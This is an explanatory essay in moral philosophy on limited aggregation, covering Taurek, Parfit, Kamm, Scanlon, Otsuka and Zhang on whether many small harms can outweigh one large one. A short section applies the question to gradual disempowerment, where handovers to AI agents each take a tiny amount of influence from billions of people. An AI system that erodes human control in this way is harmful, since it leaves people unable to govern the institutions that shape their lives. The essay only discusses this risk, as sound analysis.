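# Limited aggregation: when many small losses outweigh a few large gains

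## What does it mean for small losses to outweigh a large gain?

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy on choices between helping one person a great deal and helping many people a little. Suppose the manager of a public health service can fund only one of two programmes. One would save a young adult from dying of appendicitis, and that person would go on to live a full and healthy life. The other would spare a large number of people a mild headache lasting a day. Is there any number of headaches, even a billion or more, for which the manager should let the young adult die?

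In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) compares this choice with a second one, in which the rival programme prevents cases of paraplegia. Many people think that enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh one death, but that no number of headaches would. These answers look inconsistent at first, as Tomlin (2017) remarks in *On Limited Aggregation*, because a person who lets smaller harms add up in one case needs a reason for refusing to add them in the other. Defenders of limited aggregation try to supply that reason.

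### Claims and how strong they are

Philosophers who write about these choices use "claim" to mean the moral call a person has on a decision-maker because something is at stake for that person. The young adult has a claim on the manager, and so does everyone who faces a headache. A person whose life would go the same under either programme has no claim. Claims compete when the manager cannot satisfy them all.

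Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) defines a claim's strength, or weight, by two things: how much the person would gain from help, and how badly off they would be without it. Someone facing an early death has a strong claim on both counts. Gains and losses share one scale here. Sparing someone a headache is a gain compared with doing nothing and an avoided loss compared with an ordinary day, but the difference to the person is the same size under either description.

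Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, used the name Priority View for the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He took an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the second child special treatment, while moving to a suburb would let the first child flourish. Parfit put rough numbers on how well each life would go. In the city the healthy child is at 20 and the disabled child at 10; in the suburb they are at 25 and 9. The total is higher in the suburb, 34 to 30. A parent who gives priority to the worse off may still choose the city, if one unit for the disabled child matters more than five for the healthy one. Parfit left it to judgement how much extra weight the worse off should get.

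Giving priority to the worse off differs from believing in equality, though the two are easy to confuse. If a disaster blinded everyone who can see, people would be more equal, so someone who values equality for its own sake has to call that an improvement in one respect. Someone who only gives priority to the worse off sees nothing good in it. They give a person priority because that person's own level is low, not because others are better off. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high up find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

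### Three ways to decide

Full aggregation is the view that claims always add up across people, so that enough tiny claims outweigh any large one. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, accept it. So do people who give some finite extra weight to the worse off, because that weight only raises the number of small claims needed to outweigh a large one.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, illustrate this with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit health economists use for one year of life in full health. They imagine a very mild chronic ailment that begins at age twenty and takes away a thousandth of a QALY each year until the person dies of something else at eighty. Over those sixty years, the person loses 0.06 of a QALY. Someone who dies at twenty loses sixty QALYs, so a thousand cases of the ailment equal one death.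 A Norwegian proposal would give a QALY three times as much weight when it goes to someone with a large health burden as when it goes to someone with a small one. Under that proposal, three thousand cases would equal one death, and any larger number would still outweigh it.

The same calculation applies to headaches. If a mild headache takes a tenth off the value of a day, a billion of them far outweigh the sixty lost years. About 220,000 would be enough to match that loss, or about 660,000 with the Norwegian weight.

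Non-aggregation is the view that a decision-maker should compare claims one person at a time and never add them across people. On this view, the manager compares the young adult's claim to life with each headache separately, and the claim to life is stronger every time. It is also stronger than each person's claim to avoid paraplegia. A billion weaker claims therefore count against saving the young adult no more than one does.

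Leximin is the ranking rule that usually goes with this outlook. It ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, then, if they tie, by how the second worst-off fares, and so on. In the manager's choice it leads to the same decision, because the young adult has the most to lose and would also end up worst off. But the two can lead to different decisions because, as Voorhoeve points out, a moderately well-off person can have a stronger claim to a large gain than a badly-off person has to a small one. In the case of Nagel's children, leximin favours the city, because 10 is better than 9 for the worse-off child. Someone who looks for the strongest single claim may favour the suburb, unless priority to the worse off makes the disabled child's one-unit gain count more than five times as much.

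Pairwise comparison and leximin also differ when claims are equal. Suppose a lifeguard can rescue either one swimmer or five others. Comparing the swimmers in pairs produces only ties, and John Taurek concluded that the numbers give no reason to save the five. Leximin favours saving the five because it compares the worst-off person in each outcome and, if they are equally badly off, moves on to the second worst-off. The worst-off person drowns in both outcomes, but the second worst-off drowns only if the lifeguard saves the one.

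Leximin has some strange results when followed strictly. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, observe that anyone who always puts the worst-off person first would give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than avert a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. Luptakova and Voorhoeve know of no policymaker who has adopted leximin to guide health spending.

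Limited aggregation lies between these two positions. It lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if each is strong enough compared with it. Philosophers call such claims "relevant" to the stronger one. On the usual view, a claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant to a claim to avoid death, but a claim to avoid a headache is not. Relevant claims can still be too few to outweigh the stronger one, so two cases of paraplegia might not outweigh one death. Voorhoeve assumes for the sake of argument that a thousand would, as does the table below.

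| Position | One death or 1,000 cases of paraplegia | One death or 1 billion one-day headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Prevent the paraplegias | Prevent the headaches |
| Non-aggregation (and leximin) | Save the life | Save the life |
| Limited aggregation | Prevent the paraplegias | Save the life |

A blunter version of the third row already shapes policy in the Netherlands. Luptakova and Voorhoeve report that the country's health-care institute uses a fixed cut-off, under which people who lose less than a tenth of a QALY a year to an illness have no claim on money that could save lives instead.

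The positions in the table are only about whom to help. Tomlin stresses that someone can believe that enough headaches outweigh a death and still deny that the manager may kill a person to prevent them, or that the dying person has a duty to give up the treatment. The philosopher Larry Temkin uses limited aggregation to judge which of two outcomes is better, regardless of who could bring them about. The table also covers only cases where the manager knows who will suffer what. When the manager knows only the odds, philosophers disagree over whether to judge claims ex ante, by each person's prospects, or ex post, by the harm that somebody will actually suffer.

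### Why some philosophers refuse to add

Almost everyone adds up gains and losses within a single life. A visit to the dentist hurts but is still sensible, because the person who puts up with the drill later avoids a toothache. When the loss and the gain fall to different people, as when one person bears the pain and another avoids the toothache, the first person gets nothing to make up for the loss.

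Philosophers call this thought, that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, the separateness of persons. John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend one individual's way of choosing for himself to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously "the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued that a person whom others use for someone else's benefit gets no greater good in return and has no other life to live. In the manager's case, no one suffers more than one of the billion headaches, and relieving them does nothing for the young adult who dies.

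Chappell and Meissner reject this as an objection to utilitarianism. Taxes on high incomes take money from some people to help others, and the taxpayers aren't compensated, yet hardly anyone concludes that all such taxes are wrong. Adding up gains and losses across people also doesn't require indifference to the individuals. A decent utilitarian with one dose of antidote for two poison victims would feel torn, and would go on regretting the death of the victim who went without.

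That seems a good answer to the demand for repayment, but it is a weaker answer to the narrower idea that respect for separate lives requires a decision-maker to consider each person's claim on its own first. Luptakova and Voorhoeve trace this idea to Nagel, though Nagel himself did not think it ruled out adding claims up. He thought that adding claims and comparing them one by one were two different ways of treating people as equals, and that a plausible morality would draw on both.

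The best-known theory that proceeds person by person is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains it, moral people want to be able to justify their conduct to each person, and an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A person's complaint must rest on how he or she would fare under the principle, and nobody can complain on behalf of a group. If the alternative is another person's death, a headache sufferer has no reasonable complaint, and neither does any other headache sufferer. The same reasoning allows Scanlon to hold that a television station should interrupt a football match for millions of viewers to spare one injured man an hour of severe pain.

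### The question about influence and AI

Influence here means a person's capacity to affect collective decisions and the institutions that govern that person's life. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people have influence partly because they vote and spend, and partly because economies and states need their work. Their influence could therefore shrink as AI takes over that work, even if no AI system ever seizes power. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each handover to AI agents can look reasonable by itself while the handovers together leave people with less and less control. Suppose that one such handover brings a large gain to whoever adopts the AI and takes a very small amount of influence from each of several billion people. Can the small losses together outweigh the gain? The headache case also weighs many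 small losses against one large item, but there the large item is the death of the person who would end up worst off. Here it is a gain, and it may go to someone who is already comfortable.

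## Should the number of people count at all?

Most people think that a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one should save the five. Limited aggregation assumes this, because anyone who refuses to add up equal claims can hardly add up weaker claims against a stronger one. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977) argues that this view is mistaken.

### David and the drug

Taurek borrowed his example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. The usual answer is that the owner should save the five unless some special consideration applies, such as a promise to David or the prospect that he will negotiate a lasting peace. Taurek thought that the numbers by themselves gave the owner no reason to prefer the five.

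His argument begins with a case in which the drug belongs to David instead. David may surely use it himself, since none of the five has a right to it, and they would be murderers if they took it from him by force. If somebody told him that five deaths are far worse than one, he could ask "Worse for whom?", because the worse outcome for each person is his or her own death.

Taurek then returned to the case where someone else owns the drug, but supposed that the owner is David's friend. He thought the owner could save David without doing wrong. But liking someone does not normally cancel a serious duty. An army doctor with a little medicine left for five soldiers may not give it to a foreign friend instead just because he prefers to. So if a mere preference excuses the drug's owner, the owner probably never had a duty to save the five.

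The last step extends the permission to strangers. If David may choose the outcome that is best for himself, then anyone without special obligations may take his side and choose it too. Because Taurek believed that a person may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life, he also accepted that a bystander may save that person's arm and let the stranger die.

Taurek's position rests on his denial that five deaths are simply worse than one. He understood what it means for an outcome to be worse for somebody, but not why David, who would die if the five were saved, should have to agree that his own survival is the worse outcome. He also thought that people matter in a different way from valuable objects. If a fire threatens six equally precious objects, five in one room and one in another, anyone would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much. But a person's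 death, on his view, matters because of what that person loses, and none of the five loses more than David does. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

Taurek sees no reason to favour either side, so he would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people against one. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek said only what he himself would do, though many readers took him to mean that everyone must toss a coin.

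Taurek did allow numbers to matter indirectly. His example is a Coast Guard captain who can reach only one end of an island before a volcano erupts. If the captain tossed a coin and sailed to the less crowded end, there would be an outcry. Taurek did not deny that the captain might have a duty to sail to the larger group, but he thought the duty would come from an agreement among the people who own the ship. If they don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of saving the larger group gives each of them the best chance of rescue. Islanders who already know that they live at the sparsely populated end don't have this reason to agree.

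### Who is wronged?

Elizabeth Anscombe had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier in a short note on Foot's example, which *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons* (Munoz-Dardé 2005) quotes at length. A doctor who leaves the drug in the cupboard wrongs all six patients, because each can complain that it was there and people needed it. But if the doctor gives all of it to the one patient who needs it all, the drug is not wasted. The doctor did not owe it to any of the other five in particular, so it is hard to see which of them the doctor has wronged.

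Munoz-Dardé distinguishes two claims about numbers. The first is that they can make a choice intelligible, so that nobody would find it odd if the doctor saved the five because there were more of them. The second is that they can create a duty, so that a doctor who saved the one would be acting wrongly. She accepts the first and doubts the second. Her position is milder than Taurek's, which leaves the doctor without even a reason to prefer the five. Anscombe's question will trouble people who think that every wrong act wrongs somebody, but others can reply that a doctor who saves the one does wrong by letting more people die than necessary, even if no single patient has a grievance.

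### Parfit's reply

The weak point in the argument about David is the step from what he may do to what a stranger may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, agreed that people may give some priority to their own welfare, but he called this permission "agent-relative", meaning that each person may favour himself. It covers David when he saves himself, but not a bystander, who would be saving someone else and would lose nothing by saving the five.

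A man may perhaps keep his arm rather than save a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to keep his umbrella. A bystander choosing between one stranger's arm and another's life ought to save the life. If permissions were not agent-relative, a bystander would also have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain, and Parfit could think of nobody else who believed this.

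The case in which David is the owner's friend needs a slightly different answer. If the owner loves David, his death would be a terrible loss to the owner too, and a loss that great may override a duty to strangers. If David is only an acquaintance, Parfit expected most people to conclude that the owner should save the five.

Ownership also makes the original story more persuasive than it should be. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor (2006) moves the six patients to the wilderness, where they find a first-aid kit that none of them owns. It no longer seems outrageous to remind David that five other people will die if he takes all the medicine. Lawlor adds that even if saving David is permissible, saving the five may still be better.

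Parfit also defended the view that five deaths are simply worse than one. David can admit this and still prefer to live, because refusing so great a sacrifice is not a moral failing. Anyone who would rather have one migraine than fifty minor headaches already understands what a sum of suffering is. The sum would be about as large if fifty different people each had one of the headaches, even though none of them would feel all of it.

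This last reply is less decisive than the point about permissions. Taurek could grant that fifty headaches contain more pain than one and still deny that the extra pain gives a bystander a stronger reason. He would then have to say that a million people in pain is no worse an outcome than one person in the same pain, which Parfit thought hardly anyone could believe. That doesn't refute the view, however, and Parfit ended by appealing to equality instead: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

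### One person against two

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show why equal concern requires a rescuer to save more people without adding their claims together, since Scanlon's contractualism allows only individuals to complain. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their argument using a case in which three people need the same medicine.

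If only Alan is ill, the rescuer must save him. If Bob is ill as well and there is enough medicine for only one of them, the rescuer may save either, because their claims balance. In a third case, Christine is also ill, but she needs so little medicine that the rescuer can treat her along with Bob. If the rescuer may still choose between Alan and the other two, Christine can object that the decision is the same as it would have been without her. Alan's and Bob's presence each made a difference, so hers must too, and it does so by breaking the tie between them.

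Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference on Taurek's view as well, since the rescuer may now save her, and must save her if he saves Bob. Suppose a fourth patient, Diane, joins Bob and Christine. Kamm and Scanlon already held that the rescuer must treat that group, so Diane does not change which side he must help, yet nobody thinks Kamm and Scanlon are ignoring her. Munoz-Dardé worries that a rescuer who sees only that there is need on both sides has no reason to decide differently when Christine arrives, unless he already believes that the number of needy people matters.

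Otsuka (2000) raises a more damaging objection in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*. Bob's and Christine's claims are each equal to Alan's, so Christine's tips the balance only in combination with Bob's. That looks like the claim of a group, which Scanlon's theory does not allow. Before he rebuilt the argument in 2025, Scanlon had written to Munoz-Dardé with a doubt about larger groups. When it is three against two, the third person breaks a tie only if two claims on one side already balance two on the other, and it is hard to say that without adding the claims together.

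Otsuka's objection seems right, but it is a problem only for people who want to save the larger group without ever combining claims. Someone who accepts combining equal claims can agree with everything he says and still save Bob and Christine.

### Does equality settle it?

Taurek thought that a policy of always saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit thought that equal concern requires it. Muñoz argues that both were wrong, and he explains why by comparing their views to voting rules.

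Under majority rule, the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences. Muñoz calls this property Anonymity, and it is a good test of whether a rule treats voters as equals. But unanimity rule passes it too. Under that rule, one option beats another only if everybody prefers it, so all voters have the same veto. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule because David's interest in living is enough to block a duty to save the five, and anyone else's interest would do the same in his place.

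The tie-breaking argument depends on a second property, Responsiveness, the requirement that one more vote breaks a tie. Majority rule has this property, unlike unanimity rule. Muñoz finds Responsiveness plausible but denies that it is part of equality. A two-thirds majority rule also lacks it, and few would say that such a rule treats some voters as inferior.

Another of Kamm's arguments has a similar problem. It is better to save Bob and Christine than to save Bob alone, because this is better for Christine and worse for nobody. It is just as good to save Alan alone as to save Bob alone. We can therefore substitute Alan for Bob in the second option, so it is better to save Bob and Christine than to save Alan. Muñoz replies that Taurek can refuse the substitution, because two people may not be interchangeable in the way two ten-dollar notes are, even when neither life is worth more than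 the other. Muñoz calls Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will show whether the numbers should count.

### Going round in circles

Refusing Kamm's substitution means giving up an ordinary principle about "better than". Muñoz (2022) explains in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that Taurek has to treat saving Bob alone as no worse than saving Alan, and saving Alan as no worse than saving both Bob and Christine. By that principle, saving Bob alone should be no worse than saving both. But even Taurek agrees that it is worse, since Christine would die for nothing.

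Some of his defenders answer that a needless death makes an option worse, so that saving Bob alone ranks below saving Alan. If a hundred people could share the drug, this view oddly implies that a rescuer who saved ninety-nine of them and needlessly let one die would do worse than a rescuer who gave all of it to somebody else and let all hundred die. Muñoz also constructs a choice in which every option that causes the problem involves a needless death, so the defence does not distinguish between them. He thinks Taurek should give up the principle, on the grounds that what is good for one person and what is good for another are different dimensions of value.

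In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka describes a worse problem for anyone who compares claims one person at a time and always prefers the stronger claim. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. Ann, Ben and Cal (names added here) would each regain the use of both arms from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth patient, Dee, would regain the use of one limb with each pill.

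| Option | Ann, Ben and Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One pill each to Ann, Ben and Cal | All three regain both arms | Regains nothing |
| 2. One pill each to Ann and Ben, one to Dee | Ann and Ben regain both arms | Regains one arm |
| 3. One pill to Ann, two to Dee | Ann regains both arms | Regains both arms |
| 4. All three pills to Dee | None of them regains anything | Regains both arms and a leg |

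The doctor should prefer option 1 to option 2, because the pill would restore two of Cal's limbs but only one of Dee's. For the same reason, she should prefer option 2 to option 3, and option 3 to option 4. But when she compares option 4 with option 1, Dee stands to regain three limbs and nobody else more than two. If she may not add up the claims of Ann, Ben and Cal, she has to prefer option 4 to option 1, so her preferences form a cycle. She can avoid the cycle by adding up their claims and choosing option 1.

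In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen reports Kirsten Meyer's answer that the four patients' claims are equally strong, because all are equally badly off and all stand to gain something serious, so the doctor should give each of them a chance. Cohen objects that differences between serious harms still matter. If two people are about to fall into lava and one would suffer far more, a rescuer who can reach only one should save that person.

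Taurek never said that a bystander must always prevent the greater harm, so he can avoid some of these steps. But he must then accept that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. People who reject that conclusion and still refuse to add claims have a harder time avoiding the cycle than he does.

### Lotteries and chances

Jens Timmermann proposed a weighted lottery as an alternative to tossing a coin or going straight to the larger group. The rescuer draws one of the six people at random, with equal chances, and saves that person's whole group. The five then have a five-in-six chance of being saved, and David has a one-in-six chance. On average, a coin toss saves three people and the lottery saves about 4.3, while going straight to the larger group always saves five.

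Scanlon saw no need for the lottery. According to Doggett, he accepted that it gives weight to everybody's presence, but thought that a rescuer who has fully weighed David's claim and found more reason to save the others does David no injustice by saving them. Lawlor thinks that saving more people and giving everyone a chance both matter, so a coin toss might be right when choosing between saving a million people and a million and one, but not between one and five million.

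*Save the Five* gives a more recent argument against Taurek that also relies on chances. A die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a big one, and the rescuer doesn't know who is where. Each person has a five-in-six chance of rescue if the ship goes to the big island and a one-in-six chance if it goes to the small one. If the rescuer could settle one person's chances without affecting anyone else, surely he ought to choose the better odds. The same is true for each of the six, and choosing the better odds for all of them amounts to sending the ship to the big island, which saves five people and lets one die.

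Taurek could accept this, much as he accepted the islanders' agreement, and say that the situation changes once the rescuer knows who is where. But he would then have to say how much the rescuer must know. Learning only that the person on the small island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six seems far too little to release the rescuer from a duty to save five people. A Taurekian might require detailed knowledge of each person's life, but the view would then no longer cover most rescues of strangers. The argument is strong for anyone who judges a choice by each person's chances, though philosophers disagree about whether to judge choices that way.

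### Equal claims and unequal ones

Muñoz reports that most ethicists side with Parfit and think the numbers should count. They have good reasons, though nobody has a proof. David's permission to save himself does not extend to a bystander, and refusing to add equal claims leads to verdicts few people can accept.

But in the drug case everyone stands to lose the same thing, so choosing to save five lives rather than one does not settle whether a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, or whether a billion headaches do. The tie-breaking argument does not settle this either, because one case of paraplegia does not balance a death, so there is no tie for a second case to break. Parfit allowed that someone could count numbers when harms are equal and still prevent one great harm rather than any number of much smaller ones. That person could agree that the small harms add up to a worse outcome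 but hold that whoever faces the great harm has the more urgent claim. Defenders of limited aggregation still have to explain why paraplegia is relevant to a death and a headache is not.

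## Why may millions of viewers not outweigh one injured man?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the book that set out his contractualism, Scanlon described an accident at a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match is on the air with an hour still to run. Jones's injury won't get worse if his rescuers wait until the match ends, but he will be in agony until then. Scanlon concluded that the station should free Jones at once, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching.

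Anyone who adds up enjoyment will find it hard to agree that the viewers don't outweigh Jones. If a hundred million people each miss fifteen minutes of football, they lose 25 million hours of viewing in total. Even if an hour of Jones's agony were a million times as bad as missing an hour of the match, the viewers' total loss would be greater.

### One complaint at a time

Scanlon reached his verdict by comparing complaints in pairs. If the station waits, Jones suffers for an hour. If it cuts the broadcast, each viewer misses a quarter of an hour of football. Each viewer, if reasonable, will compare the two and drop the objection to the interruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that viewers can do this because contractualists compare reasons rather than feelings. People can withdraw an objection when they learn that somebody else has a more pressing one, even though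 learning of somebody else's worse pain would not stop their own.

In a comparison like this, only the strongest individual complaint on the other side counts against a person's complaint. Scanlon gave no weight to the viewers' combined enjoyment, because no individual experiences it. The underlying rule is that nobody may complain on behalf of a group, which Parfit called the Individualist Restriction.

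But a bilateral comparison favours the person with the strongest complaint even when the others' complaints are nearly as strong. The Encyclopedia gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for one day less. An extra day of agony is a serious burden, so the one person has the strongest complaint and must be spared, while the million suffer. A contractualist could reply that the two ordeals are equally objectionable and let the numbers break the tie, but that means treating a whole day of agony as if it made no difference.

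Scanlon began to answer this in his book by suggesting that numbers may count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, objects that Scanlon did not explain what makes a harm relevant, or how a theory based only on individual complaints can count relevant harms at all. Zhang adds that if Scanlon had explained both well, he would not have needed his separate argument about breaking ties.

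### Parfit's patients

Parfit thought the restriction was mistaken even when the burdens were far from equal. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a 2016 talk, he imagined doctors who must decide whom to treat. Jack and several other patients are all twenty-five and have conditions that will shorten their lives. The table gives the age at which each would die.

| Case | No treatment | Treatment that favours Jack | Treatment that favours the others |
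|---|---|---|---|
| Jack is worst off | Jack 30, others 70 | Jack 70, others 70 | Jack 30, others 75 |
| All are equally badly off | Everyone 30 | Jack 70, others 30 | Everyone 35, including Jack |

In both cases Jack can gain forty years and each of the others only five, so a bilateral comparison favours Jack however many other patients there are. When Jack is worst off, Parfit found this conclusion fairly plausible for eight, twelve, twenty or somewhat more other patients, but too extreme for a very large number. When everyone would otherwise die at thirty, he found it clearly false that Jack should get his forty years while a million others get nothing. With only seven others, the shared treatment adds forty years in total, as many as Jack would gain alone, and spreads them more fairly. Parfit was inclined to prefer the shared treatment even with six others, when the total is five years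 smaller.

Parfit concluded that utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits and burdens are distributed, not by counting people, as Scanlon had thought. When Jack is worst off, he should have priority because he would otherwise die forty years before everybody else, but this reason disappears when all the patients face the same early death. Parfit advised Scanlon to drop the restriction and treat the complaints of people who are worse off as stronger. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) added a simpler example, in which doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or a thousand others five more years each. The thousand could object together that they stand to lose 5,000 years.

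These cases are a serious problem for bilateral comparison, though Parfit admitted that choices between equally badly-off people with such unequal gains are uncommon. His remedy, giving extra weight to the worse off, only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh Jones's pain, so it doesn't explain the verdict that no audience is large enough.

A defender of limited aggregation can accept much of what Parfit said about Jack. On Voorhoeve's definition of a claim's strength, someone who would die at thirty has a stronger claim to five extra years than someone who would live to seventy. The other patients' claims could then be relevant to Jack's if they would all die young too, but not if only Jack would.

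### Scanlon's change of mind

According to the Encyclopedia, Scanlon resisted Parfit's advice, partly because he thought contractualism would be much more demanding without these restrictions. He has since given up bilateral comparison, though not the idea that only individuals can complain. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon says his earlier treatment of the problem was mistaken in several respects.

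In 1998 Scanlon worried that his theory gave the wrong answer when a rescuer can save either one stranger or five. He now thinks he underestimated the problem. Contractualists hold that moral principles must be justifiable in a way that takes everybody's reasons into account. Comparing a complaint with only the strongest one opposing it leaves out everybody else's reasons, so it conflicts with contractualism itself as well as with common sense.

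Under the revised theory, a person still needs a personal reason to reject a principle, but must weigh it against the reasons of everyone on the other side. Scanlon thinks these opposing reasons can add up because one person now has to consider them all. He compares this to a father who wants to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. The two requests together might be enough to bring him home early, even if neither would be enough alone.

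Now suppose that one stranger is on a rock with the tide rising, and several others are on another rock. The single stranger could not reasonably reject a principle that allows the rescuer to save the larger group. His reason to live balances the equally strong reason of one person in the group, but he has nothing left to set against the reasons of the rest. Scanlon stresses that this result does not depend on combining the others' deaths into one enormous loss. The stranger has several reasons not to insist on his own rescue, much as the father has several reasons to go home.

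### Three people against four

This shows that the rescuer may save the larger group, but it is harder to show that he must. Scanlon imagines A, B and C on one rock and W, X, Y and Z on another, and asks whether W could reasonably reject a principle that allows the rescuer to save the three instead of the four.

A's reason to live balances W's, but B and C have reasons to live too. W can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to his own, because a person may reject a principle only on his own behalf. Scanlon calls this an asymmetry, because only the reasons against rejecting a principle add up. It seems to follow that W must give way, even though his group is larger.

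Scanlon solves this by looking again at what happens if W rejects the principle. A, B and C will die, which counts against rejecting it, but X, Y and Z will live. The reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C, so nothing is left to oppose W's own reason to live. W can therefore reject the principle, and so can X, Y and Z. A can't use the same method to reject a principle that requires the rescuer to save the four. B and C would counterbalance two of the four, and A himself would counterbalance a third, but the fourth person's reason would still count against him.

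Scanlon can therefore answer Anscombe's question about who is wronged. A rescuer wrongs each of the four by saving the three. W's reason to live is no stronger because other people share his rock, but their presence means that less is lost overall if he insists on it.

Scanlon concedes that the argument may look convoluted for such an obvious conclusion. It avoids the group complaint that Otsuka found in the original tie-breaking argument. But W's complaint succeeds only because X, Y and Z are there, so anyone who already accepted adding up equal claims may see little more than a complicated way of doing so. Scanlon also assumes that once equal reasons have cancelled out, one remaining person settles the matter. This is close to what Muñoz calls Responsiveness, which Muñoz thinks does not follow from equality alone.

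The argument covers only cases where everyone has the same thing at stake. To extend it, Scanlon would need to know how many cases of paraplegia balance one death. Suppose the number is a thousand, and 1,001 people face paraplegia. Any one of them could say that the other thousand balance the death, so nothing opposes her own reason to avoid paraplegia. She would be objecting for herself, as the asymmetry requires, and the rescuer would have to help the larger group.

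Scanlon doesn't know of any satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a smaller number of greater ones. His theory needs less precision than utilitarianism because he doesn't have to measure every benefit and burden on one scale. He needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular reason is sufficient given the reasons against it, but he offers no general method for finding that answer.

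### What the station owes its viewers

If opposing reasons add up, the viewers' reasons could still outweigh Jones's, because a hundred million people each have some reason to object to the interruption. Scanlon replies that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision. Their relevance depends on how much is at stake for each person, what the decision is about and how the people are related. For example, a father has reason to go home and listen to a girl practise her music because she is his daughter. A stranger's daughter might enjoy an audience just as much, but that would not give him the same reason.

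The viewers also have a relationship with the station, which has led them to expect an uninterrupted match. Some may have planned their day around the match, and cable customers may even have paid for it. Scanlon therefore treats the case like one in which helping a third person would mean breaking a promise.

Scanlon thinks a promise can give way to a serious need, but not whenever a third person would gain more than the promisee would lose. If promises gave way that easily, nobody could rely on them. He thinks relieving Jones's pain is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint the viewers. The station then no longer owes them an uninterrupted broadcast, so they have no claims to one that could be added up.

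Routine maintenance is different because the station still has its obligations when a transmitter needs servicing. The station should therefore schedule the work for a time that interrupts the fewest viewers. The number of viewers matters here, even though each may lose the same fifteen minutes as in the rescue.

This contrast fits Scanlon's view that relevance depends on the decision, but it doesn't show that relationships matter, because someone who looked only at the size of the claims could draw the same contrast. No one is in agony while the transmitter waits for a service. Either way, the contrast helps with the question about influence, because a large gain to someone who is already comfortable may be more like maintenance than a rescue, in which case many small losses could count against it.

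Scanlon then considers viewers who are strangers with no assurance from anyone, but who would enjoy the match. He argues that if an assurance doesn't entitle people to delay the rescue, enjoyment alone doesn't either.

Scanlon still refuses to add the viewers' claims together, however, because he decides whether Jones's pain overrides the assurance before he counts the viewers. A critic could ask why breaking a hundred million assurances is no harder to justify than breaking one. Scanlon's best answer is that each viewer's entitlement depends on what the station owes that viewer, which doesn't change when more people watch. But this is still a judgement about one viewer at a time, made at an earlier stage.

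### Does the theory go in a circle?

Scanlon says that relevance is broadly a moral question. This could be awkward for contractualism. If we must know whose interests deserve consideration before we can tell what is reasonable to reject, the theory may rely on the kind of moral judgement it was meant to explain.

His defence depends on what an explanation is for. In an ordinary argument about whether an act is wrong, people can appeal to rights and duties without arguing in a circle. But contractualism is also meant to explain why anyone should take right and wrong seriously. Telling a patient who needs an organ that its owner has a right to keep it doesn't serve that purpose, because she can ask why that right should matter to her.

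Scanlon sees no circularity as long as contractualists can settle questions of relevance by their own method. They can do this for the television station by asking which principles about keeping assurances people could reasonably reject. He admits that this may not work more generally, and that the theory explains less because relevance is itself a moral notion.

This concession matters most in cases like the one about headaches. The manager of the health service hasn't promised anybody a day without a headache, so there is no assurance to examine. Scanlon can compare the headache sufferers with viewers who have only their enjoyment at stake, but then he relies on a direct judgement that a small benefit to a stranger needn't count against relief from great suffering. That judgement may be right, and using it isn't strictly circular. But people who would prevent the headaches deny something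 very close to it, so it is unlikely to persuade them.

### Zhang's account

Zhang also wants to count people without letting groups complain, but he puts more effort into explaining why some interests don't count. He starts with a stamp collector who wants a rare $900 stamp. The collector would inherit the money if his healthy seventy-two-year-old uncle died, and he could kill him by hiding his asthma medicine. Zhang thinks a better stamp collection gives the collector no reason at all to kill his uncle, rather than a weak reason outweighed by a stronger reason not to.

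Zhang calls this normative disabling, where something that usually gives people a reason to act loses its force in certain circumstances. Evidence can lose its force in a similar way. If a wall looks blue, that is normally a reason to believe it is blue, but not for someone who knows that the lighting makes every wall in the room look blue.

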